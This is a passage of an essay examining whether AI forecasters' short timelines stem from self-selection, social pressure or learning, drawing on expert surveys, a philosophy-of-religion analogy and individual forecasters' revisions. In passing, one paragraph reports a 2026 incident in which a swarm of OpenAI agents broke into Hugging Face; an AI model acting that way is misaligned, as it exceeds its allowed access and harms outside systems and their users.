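Futurists gave slightly earlier dates than even the AGI researchers, though they presumably know less about the engineering. This favours selection over learning, since futurists should have been closer to the general public if insiders gave early dates because they knew more. But the predictions made since 2000 include only six from futurists, and AI Impacts warns that the samples are small and ambiguous.

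Müller and Bostrom followed with a more systematic survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which reported answers collected from four groups in 2012 and 2013. They avoided the term AGI and asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The last column of the table gives the average probability that the long-run effect of such a machine, if it exists, would be an existential catastrophe.

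| Group | Invited | Answered | Median year for a 50% chance | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 2048 | 18% |
| Attendees of two 2012 conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 | 2040 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | about 250 | 26 | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 2050 | 8% |

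In Müller and Bostrom's survey, people who attended AGI conferences expected high-level machine intelligence ten years earlier than the most-cited AI authors did, which is half the gap that AI Impacts found. The two groups differed by only two years on when there would be a 10% chance of it. AI Impacts used predictions that people had chosen to make publicly, whereas Müller and Bostrom wrote to everyone on a list, so the wider gap may partly reflect who chooses to make public predictions.

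The two groups disagreed much more about what would happen next. The median AGI conference-goer gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence, while the median top-cited author gave 50%. Nearly half of the AGI group, but none of the top-cited authors, thought that whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software) might be among the most important approaches to building high-level machine intelligence.

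Müller and Bostrom describe the attendees of the philosophy conference as mostly theorists who often criticise large claims about easy progress in AI. The attendees' timeline was close to those of the two technical groups, but their probability of catastrophe was closer to the AGI group's. People can evidently worry about AI without expecting it soon, so selecting people who worry doesn't necessarily select people with short timelines.

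A few years earlier, answers had differed even more between conferences. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 123 attendees voted on how soon machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Fifty said it would take more than 50 years, and another 50 said it would never happen. The 21 people who answered a survey at a 2009 conference on AGI gave 2045 as the year by which AI had an even chance of doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize. The questions differed, but three years of progress in AI probably explains little of the contrast.

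### Who answers the survey

Differences in response rates also skewed Müller and Bostrom's pooled result. AGI conference-goers made up 20% of those invited but 42% of respondents, because 65% of them replied, compared with 10% of the Greek researchers. The pooled median year for a 50% chance was 2040, which mostly reflects the AGI group's answers. That group's median was also 2040, while every other group's was 2048 or later.

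Müller and Bostrom expected that people who doubted the value of their survey might not respond, so their invitation asked people to answer "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI research since the 1960s and had given a keynote at the 2011 conference, still refused, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom then picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to answer.

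Müller and Bostrom emailed 28 people who had not responded to their survey, and three then answered. The one from the philosophy conference gave a date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence that was 55 years later than that group's median, while the two top-cited authors' answers were 25 years earlier than theirs. Müller and Bostrom said that the sample was too small for a confident judgement, but that they had found no support for the worry that non-respondents expect AI later. That worry still applies to the 25 who didn't answer, because people who respond to a further email are probably more like the original respondents than like the AI critic Hubert Dreyfus, who refused to take part.

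A survey's response rate determines how far the people who didn't answer could shift the median. Of the 111 AGI conference-goers, 39 didn't answer. If all 39 expected high-level machine intelligence later than every respondent did, the median for the whole group would be at the 78th percentile of the answers received. If all 39 expected it earlier, the median would be at the 24th percentile. When fewer than half of a group answers, the missing people could in principle put the median anywhere, including never.

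Response rates in the large surveys of AI researchers are well below half. Baobao Zhang and colleagues had a 17% response rate in their 2019 survey of researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences. Katja Grace and colleagues, who run the largest series of surveys, received answers in 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published in top AI venues, about 15% of those they contacted. Suppose half of all researchers expect AGI by 2060 and half expect it later. If 20% of the first group and 10% of the second reply, the overall response rate is 15%, and two-thirds of respondents expect AGI by 2060, compared with half of all researchers.

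A low response rate doesn't prove that a survey is biased in this way. Researchers ignore most of their email for reasons unrelated to AGI, and if 15% of those with short timelines and 15% of those with long timelines reply, non-response doesn't bias the result. Survey organisers can check whether respondents resemble other authors in citation counts, employers and countries, which are all public, but they can't look up non-respondents' timelines, the trait that would cause the bias.

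### The Summit on Existential Security and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel

Two surveys from the first half of 2026 give the clearest current contrast. In February, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on existential risk, surveyed attendees, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. In April and May, the panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) answered a similar question. Its experts include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The table adds the 2023 survey of AI authors, whose organisers asked the question in two ways.

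| Group | Date | What AI must be able to do | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees | February 2026 | Fully automate more than 90% of roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2033 |
| Panel experts | April–May 2026 | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour | 2050 (if AGI arrives before 2100) |
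| Panel superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 (if AGI arrives before 2100) |
| AI authors | Autumn 2023 | Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| AI authors | Autumn 2023 | Do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 |

The Summit attendees also agreed with one another much more than the AI authors did. Half of them gave a year between 2031 and 2036, while the middle half of the answers in the 2023 survey ran from about 2045 to after 2120. The threshold model in the previous section produces this kind of agreement when a sharp filter decides who joins, but learning and social pressure could produce it too. People who agree closely on the median year can also each be unsure. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, one of the best-known forecasters with a short timeline, gave 2027 as his 10th percentile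 for the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and 2195 as his 90th.

The attendees agreed far less about danger. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. Half of the estimates were between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The question covered all causes, not only AI. In the 2023 survey, the median AI author gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

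The lowest probability of catastrophe any attendee gave was 5%. This is what we would expect if people join the field because they think even a small chance of catastrophe justifies a career working on it. The wide spread of answers above 5% suggests that many of them don't need to think catastrophe is likely. Attendees with shorter timelines tended to give higher probabilities of catastrophe, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

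Critics objected that the organisers had chosen guests partly for agreeing with a particular set of ideas, then polled them after giving them memos by prominent members of the same circle. An organiser accepted that the group was heavily selected, but thought that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. People who worry about AI's present harms and doubt that AGI is near tend to call themselves AI ethicists, and few of them would attend a summit on existential security. A survey of this group is a fair record of what its members think, but it is misleading to quote it as the opinion of AI experts.

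### How much the definitions could explain

The Summit attendees' median is 17 years earlier than the panel experts'. Some of that gap comes from the form of the question. The panel's year assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. To find the year by which the same expert would give AGI an even chance without that assumption, one needs the point where the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The panel's conditional median is 2050 and its 75% point is 2065, so the answer is around 2057. On a like-for-like basis, then, the gap is about 24 years, not 17. (This treats the panel's median answers as if they belonged to one person, which is only roughly right.)

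Each definition is stricter than the other in some ways. The Summit's definition includes physical work. Several attendees said that this had pushed their dates later, and one would have answered one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs. The panel's definition requires AI to beat strong professionals in every non-physical occupation, while the Summit's leaves out almost a tenth of roles. The panel's definition also requires the AI to be on sale, while the Summit's requires only that it be possible to build. The net effect of these differences is unknown.

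The Forecasting Research Institute also used an unusual question, asking panelists for the probability that more than half of them would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and for the year in which this would happen. So the 2050 figure is a prediction about other panelists' opinions. A panelist who expects to recognise AGI in 2040 might reasonably think that a majority will take until 2045. After critics pointed out that an earlier question had also asked panelists to predict one another's views, the institute revised its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the forum post that announced the panel. A user called titotal published a full account of the error.

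The 2023 survey is the best evidence of how much wording can matter. Researchers from the same population put the automation of every task in 2047 and the automation of every occupation in 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two years should be close together, but they are 69 years apart, about four times the gap between the Summit and the panel. Wording alone could therefore explain the whole gap between the Summit and the panel, although nothing shows that it does.

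Wording affects answers less when a question asks about a specific milestone. The panel also predicted when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. So the experts expect rapid progress in the near term, with AI doing a day's programming work within four years, but they think a lot will remain to be done before AGI, which they expect about two decades later. Measurement constrains this later part of the forecast least.

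The superforecasters didn't build careers in AI, yet they expected AGI three years earlier than the experts and the eight-hour milestone two years earlier. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the selection argument. However, the panel's experts are a broad group that includes many economists and policy researchers, so selection for short timelines may not have affected them much. The panel therefore seems to be better evidence about people around the AI field than about people who forecast AI for a living.

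### Anthropic's employees and the American public

In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) put mostly the same questions to Anthropic staff and to US adults. The researchers work with Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. Ninety-one percent of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults.

The details of the method come from a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an online panel between 11 and 23 August, and Anthropic polled 1,334 employees from every department between 9 and 12 August. The questionnaire listed eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, and asked when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled professional. It didn't define AGI. The adults could answer "don't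 know", and 12% to 21% did, depending on the question. The employees could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

Sacher and colleagues left out "don't know" answers, which at most 21% of adults gave to any question. If 21% gave that answer to the Nobel question, the 39% who said yes would be 31% of everyone asked. Even if every undecided adult had said yes, the total would be only 52%, so the missing answers can't account for much of the gap.

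A more serious limitation is that the figures are shares of people who said yes, not probabilities. Suppose every adult thinks there is a 45% chance of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, every employee thinks there is a 60% chance, and people say yes if they think it more likely than not. The survey would show 0% against 100%, although the two groups' estimates differ by only 15 percentage points. The effect is less extreme with real people, but the gap between 39% and 91% still doesn't measure how far apart the underlying beliefs are.

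The two groups also differ in many other ways. Morning Consult weighted its sample to match the US population by age, sex, race, education, region and income, while Anthropic didn't weight its staff's responses. A young software engineer at Anthropic differs from the average American adult partly in age and occupation. A comparison with similar engineers at a bank or a hospital would show much more about what people who choose to work at an AI company believe.

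Still, employees and adults in the survey largely agree about what AI can do today but disagree about how fast it will improve. If employees expected more because they had a better view of current systems, the two groups should have disagreed about the present as well. The disagreement could reflect a difference in temperament, but it could also reflect access to evidence about the rate of improvement, since Anthropic's employees see new models before the public does.

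Experience at work may matter too. Sacher and colleagues found that 59% of the staff said AI let them finish a task in a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. The average employee expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, while the average US worker expected 28%. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, so an Anthropic engineer who expects AI to do most of their work is partly describing the present. A nurse or an electrician who expects much less could be just as well informed, because they are making predictions about different jobs.

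In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues infer that staff and the public share a theory of the labour market but differ in their experience of AI. The finding shows that the employees reason from their expectations much as other people do. It doesn't show where those expectations came from, because people who were already enthusiastic about AI when they joined Anthropic would reason in the same way.

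Pew Research Center (2025) also found that AI experts were far more positive than the US public about what AI could do, and that male experts were more optimistic than female experts. Self-selection into AI careers would explain the gap between experts and the public. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public. People who didn't choose to work on AI are evidently optimistic about it too, so some of the difference between experts and the public probably comes from education, class or interest in technology.

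### Concern and familiarity with safety concepts

If insiders are more worried because they know more, then among experts, those who know more should also be more worried. Severin Field tested this in 2025 by asking 111 AI experts about the risks of advanced AI and their familiarity with AI safety concepts. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. The experts least concerned about catastrophic risk were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts.

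Supporters of AI safety work can read this as evidence of learning. On this reading, unconcerned experts haven't seen the main arguments, so their lack of concern is only weak evidence about whether the arguments are good. Critics can read the same result as evidence of selection, with familiarity a sign of prior sympathy. People who already find dangerous AI plausible would go on to read about it, and people who find it silly would stop early, as in Trammell's model of people dropping out of a long argument.

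The two explanations predict different results from teaching experts the concepts. Suppose 50 experts know the concepts and 50 don't, and that 30 of the first group and 10 of the second are concerned. If learning the concepts causes the concern, explaining them to the second group should raise its number from 10 towards 30. If prior sympathy causes it, the number should stay near 10. An experimenter could explain the concepts to a random half of the unfamiliar experts and compare them with the other half some weeks later. Field's survey recorded each expert only once, so it can't show which explanation is right.

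Müller and Bostrom's survey of attendees at a philosophy conference offers a little support for learning as the explanation. Most attendees were theorists, and many were sceptical of claims about rapid progress, yet the respondents gave catastrophe a much higher probability than the two technical groups did. However, only 49% of attendees replied, and Dreyfus was among those who didn't, so selection may have shaped this result too.

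### The comparison groups are selected too

Defenders of the field object to using outsiders as a neutral baseline. A superforecaster or economist who became convinced that AI was dangerous may have left to work on AI safety, and would then count as an insider. The remaining generalists would be those who were not convinced, so their low estimates would partly reflect who had left.

In the threshold model's example population, the average log-odds correspond to a 12% chance of AGI by the date in question. If the 2% of people with the highest estimates leave, the average falls only to 11%, but if the highest fifth leave, it falls to 7%. Departures therefore matter only if a large share of a group has gone, and few generalist forecasters have the opportunity to move into AI safety. The effect could be stronger in a small circle of people who already move between forecasting and effective altruism.

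Superforecasters are a better comparison group than most because they usually earned the title for reasons unrelated to AI. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, most of the panel's superforecasters qualified in a geopolitical forecasting tournament in the early 2010s, and the rest through a strong record on a public forecasting website. However, they also agreed to take regular surveys about AI for three years, which would appeal more to people interested in the subject. And their accuracy on questions about elections and treaties may not carry over to a question about 2050.

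Defenders also say that outsiders avoid views that sound strange. For much of AI's history, a respected professor who predicted human-level machines within 20 years risked looking like a crank, while a cautious answer carried no such risk. Müller and Bostrom coined a new term for their questionnaire because they feared that "singularity" or "artificial general intelligence" would associate it with particular groups. Anonymity lets a professor admit to an embarrassing belief, but it doesn't correct for ideas the professor never considered because colleagues laughed at them.

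The same pressure works in reverse inside the field, where a long timeline may be the embarrassing answer. If insiders shade their dates earlier and outsiders shade theirs later, the gap between them overstates their real disagreement, and the best estimate lies somewhere between the two. Correcting only the insiders' dates would then move the estimate too far towards the outsiders'. AI Impacts partly allowed for this when it said that some of the gap should come from excessive pessimism among people who had not joined the field. But it attributed most of the bias to the smaller group for a reason that covers only the effect of who joins, and a norm against strange-sounding views could affect a large profession as easily as a small one.

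### What one-time surveys can't separate

The median of 2033 given by the 59 people at the Summit in February 2026 doesn't show whether they expected AGI that early before they joined the field. They could all have expected it in the early 2030s as students and joined for that reason. They could also have expected it around 2060, joined out of curiosity, and moved their dates forward as evidence came in. A larger sample, a sharper definition or a perfect response rate wouldn't show which happened.

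Surveying the same people again is more informative. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters in the summer of 2025, and again in the spring of 2026, what level AI would reach by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale. On this scale, created by the statistician Nate Silver, level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups fell by about half in nine months. The average among members of the public rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

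These are the same individuals, so a change in membership can't explain the rise. The superforecasters moved towards the experts' view, as they would if the experts had seen the evidence earlier, but they might also have absorbed the same enthusiastic news coverage. The 264 also include only those who completed both surveys, and panelists who lost interest in AI are the most likely to have dropped out.

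Repeated surveys that draw a new sample each time lack this advantage. The share of US adults who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% in August 2026 to 44% in September, but the September figure comes from a second sample of 7,613 people. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, notes that an average forecast can move entirely because different people are forecasting, so it follows named individuals. Three researchers at the AI Futures Project, including Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their AGI dates later during 2025, and in 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again. These revisions in both directions are hard to reconcile with the idea that priors alone fix the forecasts of people with short timelines.

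Even a panel that follows the same people for years starts after they have chosen their careers. Finding out whether expecting transformative AI led them into the field requires evidence from before that choice.

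## What people believed before they entered a field

Nobody has collected records of what AI forecasters believed before they entered the field. Such records would show how much of their outlook came from self-selection and how much from what happened to them afterwards. Philosophers have come closest to collecting this kind of record, for a field that is also suspected of self-selection.

### The beliefs of philosophers of religion

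Philosophers of religion study the arguments for and against the existence of God, among other things. Most of them believe in God, unlike most other philosophers. Kraay (2013), in *Method and Madness in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy of Religion*, reports that 295 of the 1,803 respondents with doctorates in the PhilPapers survey of philosophers' views accepted or leaned towards theism, or about 16%. Among the 101 who specialised in philosophy of religion, 70 did, or about 69%. A survey of 802 people in 2011 and 2012, which Kraay also cites, found 73.1% theists among specialists and 23.9% among everyone else. Neither survey defined theism, but that can hardly explain a gap of about 50 points.

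In the PhilPapers figures, about one theist in four specialised in philosophy of religion, compared with one atheist in 63, so a theist was about 15 times as likely to be a specialist. If no specialist had ever switched between theism and atheism, that ratio would measure how strongly belief draws people into the subject. But the ratio could also arise because specialists have met good arguments that other philosophers never study.

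Belief may also affect who stays. Kraay reports that jobs in the subfield are very hard to get, and that graduate students routinely hear advice to play down their interest in it or give it up. People with a mild interest are presumably the most likely to take that advice.

### Asking specialists how they got there

In *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, De Cruz (2018) anonymously surveyed academic philosophers of religion, including graduate students, about why they had chosen the field, what they believed and whether their beliefs had changed. De Cruz recruited them through a mailing list and two philosophy blogs. Of the 150 people who took part, 139 answered enough to be included. Two graduate students sorted the written answers into categories without knowing the writers' ages, genders or countries, and settled their disagreements by discussion.

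Sixty-one percent of the respondents were theists, nearly all of them Christian, and 18% were atheists. When asked why they had specialised, 43.9% mentioned their religious upbringing, religious identity or both. A third mentioned philosophical interest, and a fifth their education, such as an inspiring professor. Only ten people, all Christians, said they wanted to spread or defend a view about religion.

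Some atheists had religious motives too. One professor had been a devout child, lost her faith during an introductory university philosophy course, and has since been trying to understand what happened to her. An argument changed her mind, which led her into the field, so her case involves both learning and self-selection.

The respondents described how their religious beliefs had changed over time:

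| Reported change | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Other, often a complicated history | 33 |
| Little or no change | 25 |
| Same beliefs, better grounded or more sophisticated | 23 |
| Same beliefs, held less rigidly | 22 |
| From religious belief to atheism or agnosticism | 17 |
| From atheism or agnosticism to religious belief | 13 |
| From one religious view to another | 5 |

De Cruz also found that 12 of the 33 current atheists and agnostics had once been believers, while only 11 of the 85 current theists had once been atheists or agnostics. De Cruz's explanation is that the subject attracts people who find religion important, who are more likely to have grown up religious, while lifelong atheists have less reason to take it up.

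Reversing those 23 changes suggests that the group began with roughly 86 theists and 32 atheists or agnostics, compared with 85 and 33 now. So the theist majority existed from the start, as expected under the selection argument.

But learning could have favoured theism. Eleven of the 32 original nonbelievers became theists, about a third, while 12 of the 86 original theists lost their belief, about a seventh. If the specialists had started out evenly divided and changed sides at those rates, about 60% would now be theists. I would not put much weight on rates from so few people, especially since nonbelievers who go into philosophy of religion may be unusually open to persuasion. They do show that a good number of people can change sides in both directions while the majority stays stable.

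### The selection reading and its limits

Adriano Mannino, quoted in Skeptic Ink's *Philosophy 101 (philpapers induced) #8*, used an earlier version of these data to argue for selection. In that version, 11.8% of 136 respondents had moved to atheism or agnosticism and 8.1% to theism. Mannino reasoned that if studying the subject moves people away from theism on balance, the specialists must have been even more theistic before they began, so expertise can't have produced their theist majority.

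The reasoning is fine, but the net movement in those figures is about five people. In the published version, 17 people moved one way and 13 the other, and 30 coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven more than half the time. Mannino also granted that theists might be staying for good reasons while others left for bad ones, though he thought this very unlikely.

*Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*, an essay from Reflections on What Matters, concedes that theists are more likely to choose philosophy of religion, but argues that the wider profession is selected too. Religious undergraduates will tend to study something else if they find philosophy hostile to religion. The essay offers no data on what students believe before their first philosophy course, so its claim about the wider profession is as untested as the usual claim about AI forecasters.

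De Cruz acknowledges the weaknesses of self-reports. Respondents may not know everything that influenced them, and philosophers like to think that arguments move them, so the survey probably understates other influences. People also tend to recall their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. The survey reached only people who were still in the field, so the count of 17 is too low if philosophers who lose their faith tend to move on to other subjects. Many of those who lost their faith did so as undergraduates, before they could have specialised, so it is unclear how much of the change came after they entered the field.

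De Cruz doesn't think self-selection alone requires anyone to revise their views. A Christian philosopher who learns that a religious upbringing led them into philosophy hasn't learned that Christians are worse at it. De Cruz worries more about options that nobody in the field considers. Someone who has argued carefully for one of three answers to a puzzle should become less confident on learning that the puzzle book originally listed thirty. AI forecasters who came to the subject through the same few scenarios have a similar reason for doubt.

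### AI forecasters who moved their dates

The evidence on AI consists of individual histories, which can show that something happens but not how often. Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's are the most complete. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their past median dates for AGI, which the group defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

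| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | late 2030 | early 2035 |

Neither of them started with a short timeline. Both men's first recorded dates are later than 2050, the median that the most-cited AI authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave for a roughly similar milestone. A filter that admitted only people who expected AGI within twenty years would have kept them out. They could still have entered because of the stakes. Kokotajlo had been following AI since about 2013 and thought AGI might well arrive in his lifetime.

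The early entries are less reliable than they look. Kokotajlo's 2018 date is a guess based on the 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040 that he gave on Metaculus. His median moved about twenty years earlier during 2020, but the later date was for a "point of no return", so some of the shift may be due to the different question.

Lifland's history is more instructive because in 2021 he was applying the correction critics recommend, discounting the views of people in AI safety on the grounds that they were selected for short timelines. By July 2022 he had concluded that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, and he moved his median ten years earlier. The discount may still have been reasonable in 2021.

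Lifland attributes moving his forecast from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 partly to "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". Those people may have had good arguments, or he may have drifted towards the views of those around him, and he may not know which. He also writes that he has forgotten exactly why his median fell by twelve years between 2022 and 2024. If a professional forecaster can't reconstruct a change that large two years later, philosophers' accounts of their student days deserve some caution too.

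Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing about the gaps between high benchmark scores and real automation. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) later moved Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians about a year and a half earlier, partly because METR's measurements had shown AI improving faster than they expected. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace programmers, from three years of human work to one. This was a judgement, based on how impressed he was by one new model, Claude Opus 4.6.

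The group's members also defer to one another's estimates. According to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that the extra speed AI gives programmers was doubling about every three and a half months. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly because Lifland and another researcher thought the doubling was slower. Deferring to them made the forecast later, but it also makes the group's agreement weaker evidence than if each member had worked alone.

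In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI itself caused most of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called this very unexpected. All the group's forecasters now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

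Forecasters elsewhere have also changed their estimates. Ajeya Cotra wrote a forecast centred on the 2050s, which Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls the landmark AI timelines forecast of the early 2020s. Cotra, who now works at METR, reported in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that predictions about software engineering made in January 2026 already looked much too conservative within weeks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that its author's probability of AI fully automating AI research and development by the end of 2028 rose from about 15% to just under 30%. That increase corresponds to evidence a little over twice as likely if the automation is coming by then as if it is not. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) admits that his March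 2025 forecasts, which critics had said repeated industry hype, were too slow.

These people often changed their forecasts at the same time, so it is hard to say whether they were responding to evidence or to one another. Wiblin (2026) recalls that short timelines spread through the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and that by the end of the year timelines had become longer than they were before those models appeared. Wiblin asks whether the cause was mood or a series of surprising research results. Many people revised their dates again after METR's November estimate. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collects the changes, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's new expectation of superintelligence by 2030, but notes that many people remain sceptical.

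Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* draws on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. Many had come to think AGI was further off than they had thought, and were relieved, but they remained as committed to their cause as before. If people enter AI safety because they are worried, longer timelines won't necessarily make them leave.

### Moving into the community

Interviewers have mostly asked AI safety researchers about their current views. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024 about what human-level AI would look like, how it could cause a catastrophe and what the AI safety community had got wrong. McLean asked them to answer from their own understanding and not defer to others, but did not ask how they had come to their views. McLean acknowledges that all of them already took existential risk from AI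 at least somewhat seriously. Several of the mistakes they named relate to social pressure, such as the community being too insular and doing too little independent thinking.

Sempere says that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the AI industry and many AI safety groups are, often come to see AI as more dangerous. He takes this as a sign of social pressure, since people taken out of their usual surroundings are easier to persuade of false beliefs as well as true ones. His involvement in a rationality camp for young people made him more suspicious. But he gives no numbers, and there are explanations other than social pressure. Newcomers to the Bay Area meet people who build AI systems, and those who move there were probably already becoming convinced that AI is dangerous.

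Joining a field doesn't always make people more alarmed. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes how its author, after years of reading LessWrong, was frightened by a 2022 essay there on why AI would probably kill everyone. Getting more involved in effective altruism and AI safety made the author more moderate, expecting economic upheaval more than extinction. That view changed because of a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outsiders respond to events too. *The Education of a Doomer* (2026) recounts a blogger's shift from general optimism about AI to extreme concern, and explains topic by topic what the blogger used to believe and why.

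A changed estimate need not reflect new evidence. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, the author's risk estimate rose mostly because the author decided it had been a mistake to shrink the result of a detailed model more than tenfold to allow for other considerations. New evidence about AI accounted for only a modest part of the rise.

### People who became more sceptical

A survey of AI safety workers would miss people who considered joining the field but became too sceptical to do so. One such person, who had a background in mathematics and computer science, described the change on the Effective Altruism Forum. The cause had been tempting to believe in because it offered cosmic significance to someone who already had interesting and well-paid skills. Words like "self-driving" had also made software seem more like an agent than it was. After noticing these biases, the writer became much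 more sceptical and gave up the idea of working in AI safety.

*Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* describes how its author lived with AI alignment researchers for a few months and absorbed many of their arguments. Doubts had been building for some time when the author read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which did much to popularise worries about AI. The book destroyed the author's confidence in the usual story of how AI leads to doom. In Trammell's model, the people who hear the whole case are mostly believers, but reading the whole case can also make a believer lose confidence. *My AI vibes are shifting* describes a milder change, from a risk estimate of about 5% to about 1% over a couple of years, though its author still calls AI a very serious issue.

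Accounts like these come from people who thought their change of mind was worth writing about, and people whose views stay the same for a decade rarely publish essays about that.

### A study that starts with applicants

A training programme such as MATS could run the missing study. All applicants would first tell outside researchers how likely they thought AGI was by several fixed dates, under a stated definition, and give a separate risk estimate. The programme's selectors would never see the answers, and applicants would know this, because some would otherwise write what they thought the selectors wanted. The researchers would ask similar graduates who had not applied the same questions. They would then question everyone again every six months for several years, including applicants who were rejected, turned down a place or later left the field.

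Suppose that applicants to a programme initially give an average probability of 40% to AGI by some date, and other graduates give 12%. Three years later, the averages are 60% for admitted applicants, 50% for rejected applicants and 16% for other graduates. In log-odds, about three-quarters of the final gap between admitted applicants and other graduates existed before the programme began. About a fifth came from getting in, and the small remainder came from applicants responding more strongly than other graduates to the same public news.

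Comparing accepted and rejected applicants is fair only if the two groups were alike to begin with. Selectors choose people they find promising, who may learn faster or share the selectors' opinions. Comparing people just above and just below the cut-off would help, and choosing among borderline applicants by lottery would be better still. If individual changes of belief have a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, a manageable sample of around 100 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference in the example. Rejected applicants have little reason to keep answering surveys, so the researchers would have to pay them.

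To tell learning from social pressure, the programme could also assign some fellows at random to the Bay Area and others to a city with few AI researchers, and give both groups the same data and mentors. It could score everyone's forecasts on short-range questions about AI. If fellows' timelines shorten and their short-range forecasts improve, they have probably learned something. Pressure alone would shorten timelines without improving those forecasts.

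Such a study would take years, and if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, it would finish too late to be of much use. Studying old predictions would be quicker. Kokotajlo made a dated forecast on Metaculus in 2018, and other people who went on to forecast AI professionally probably made similar ones. A researcher could take everyone who predicted on Metaculus between 2018 and 2020 when AGI would arrive, find out who later took a paid forecasting job, and compare their early answers with everyone else's. This would miss the first stage of self-selection, because Metaculus users had already chosen to spend their spare time forecasting, but it would show whether those who became professional forecasters had expected AGI sooner than those who didn't.

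## Debates between believers and sceptics, and forecasts that have come due

The third step of the selection argument is that evidence about AI is too weak to move people far from their initial views. Following applicants for years would test this, but researchers have already used two quicker methods. They paid believers and sceptics to debate for months, and they scored old forecasts against what happened. The debates changed hardly anyone's risk estimate. In the scored forecasts, AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters did so by more.

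### The 2022 tournament

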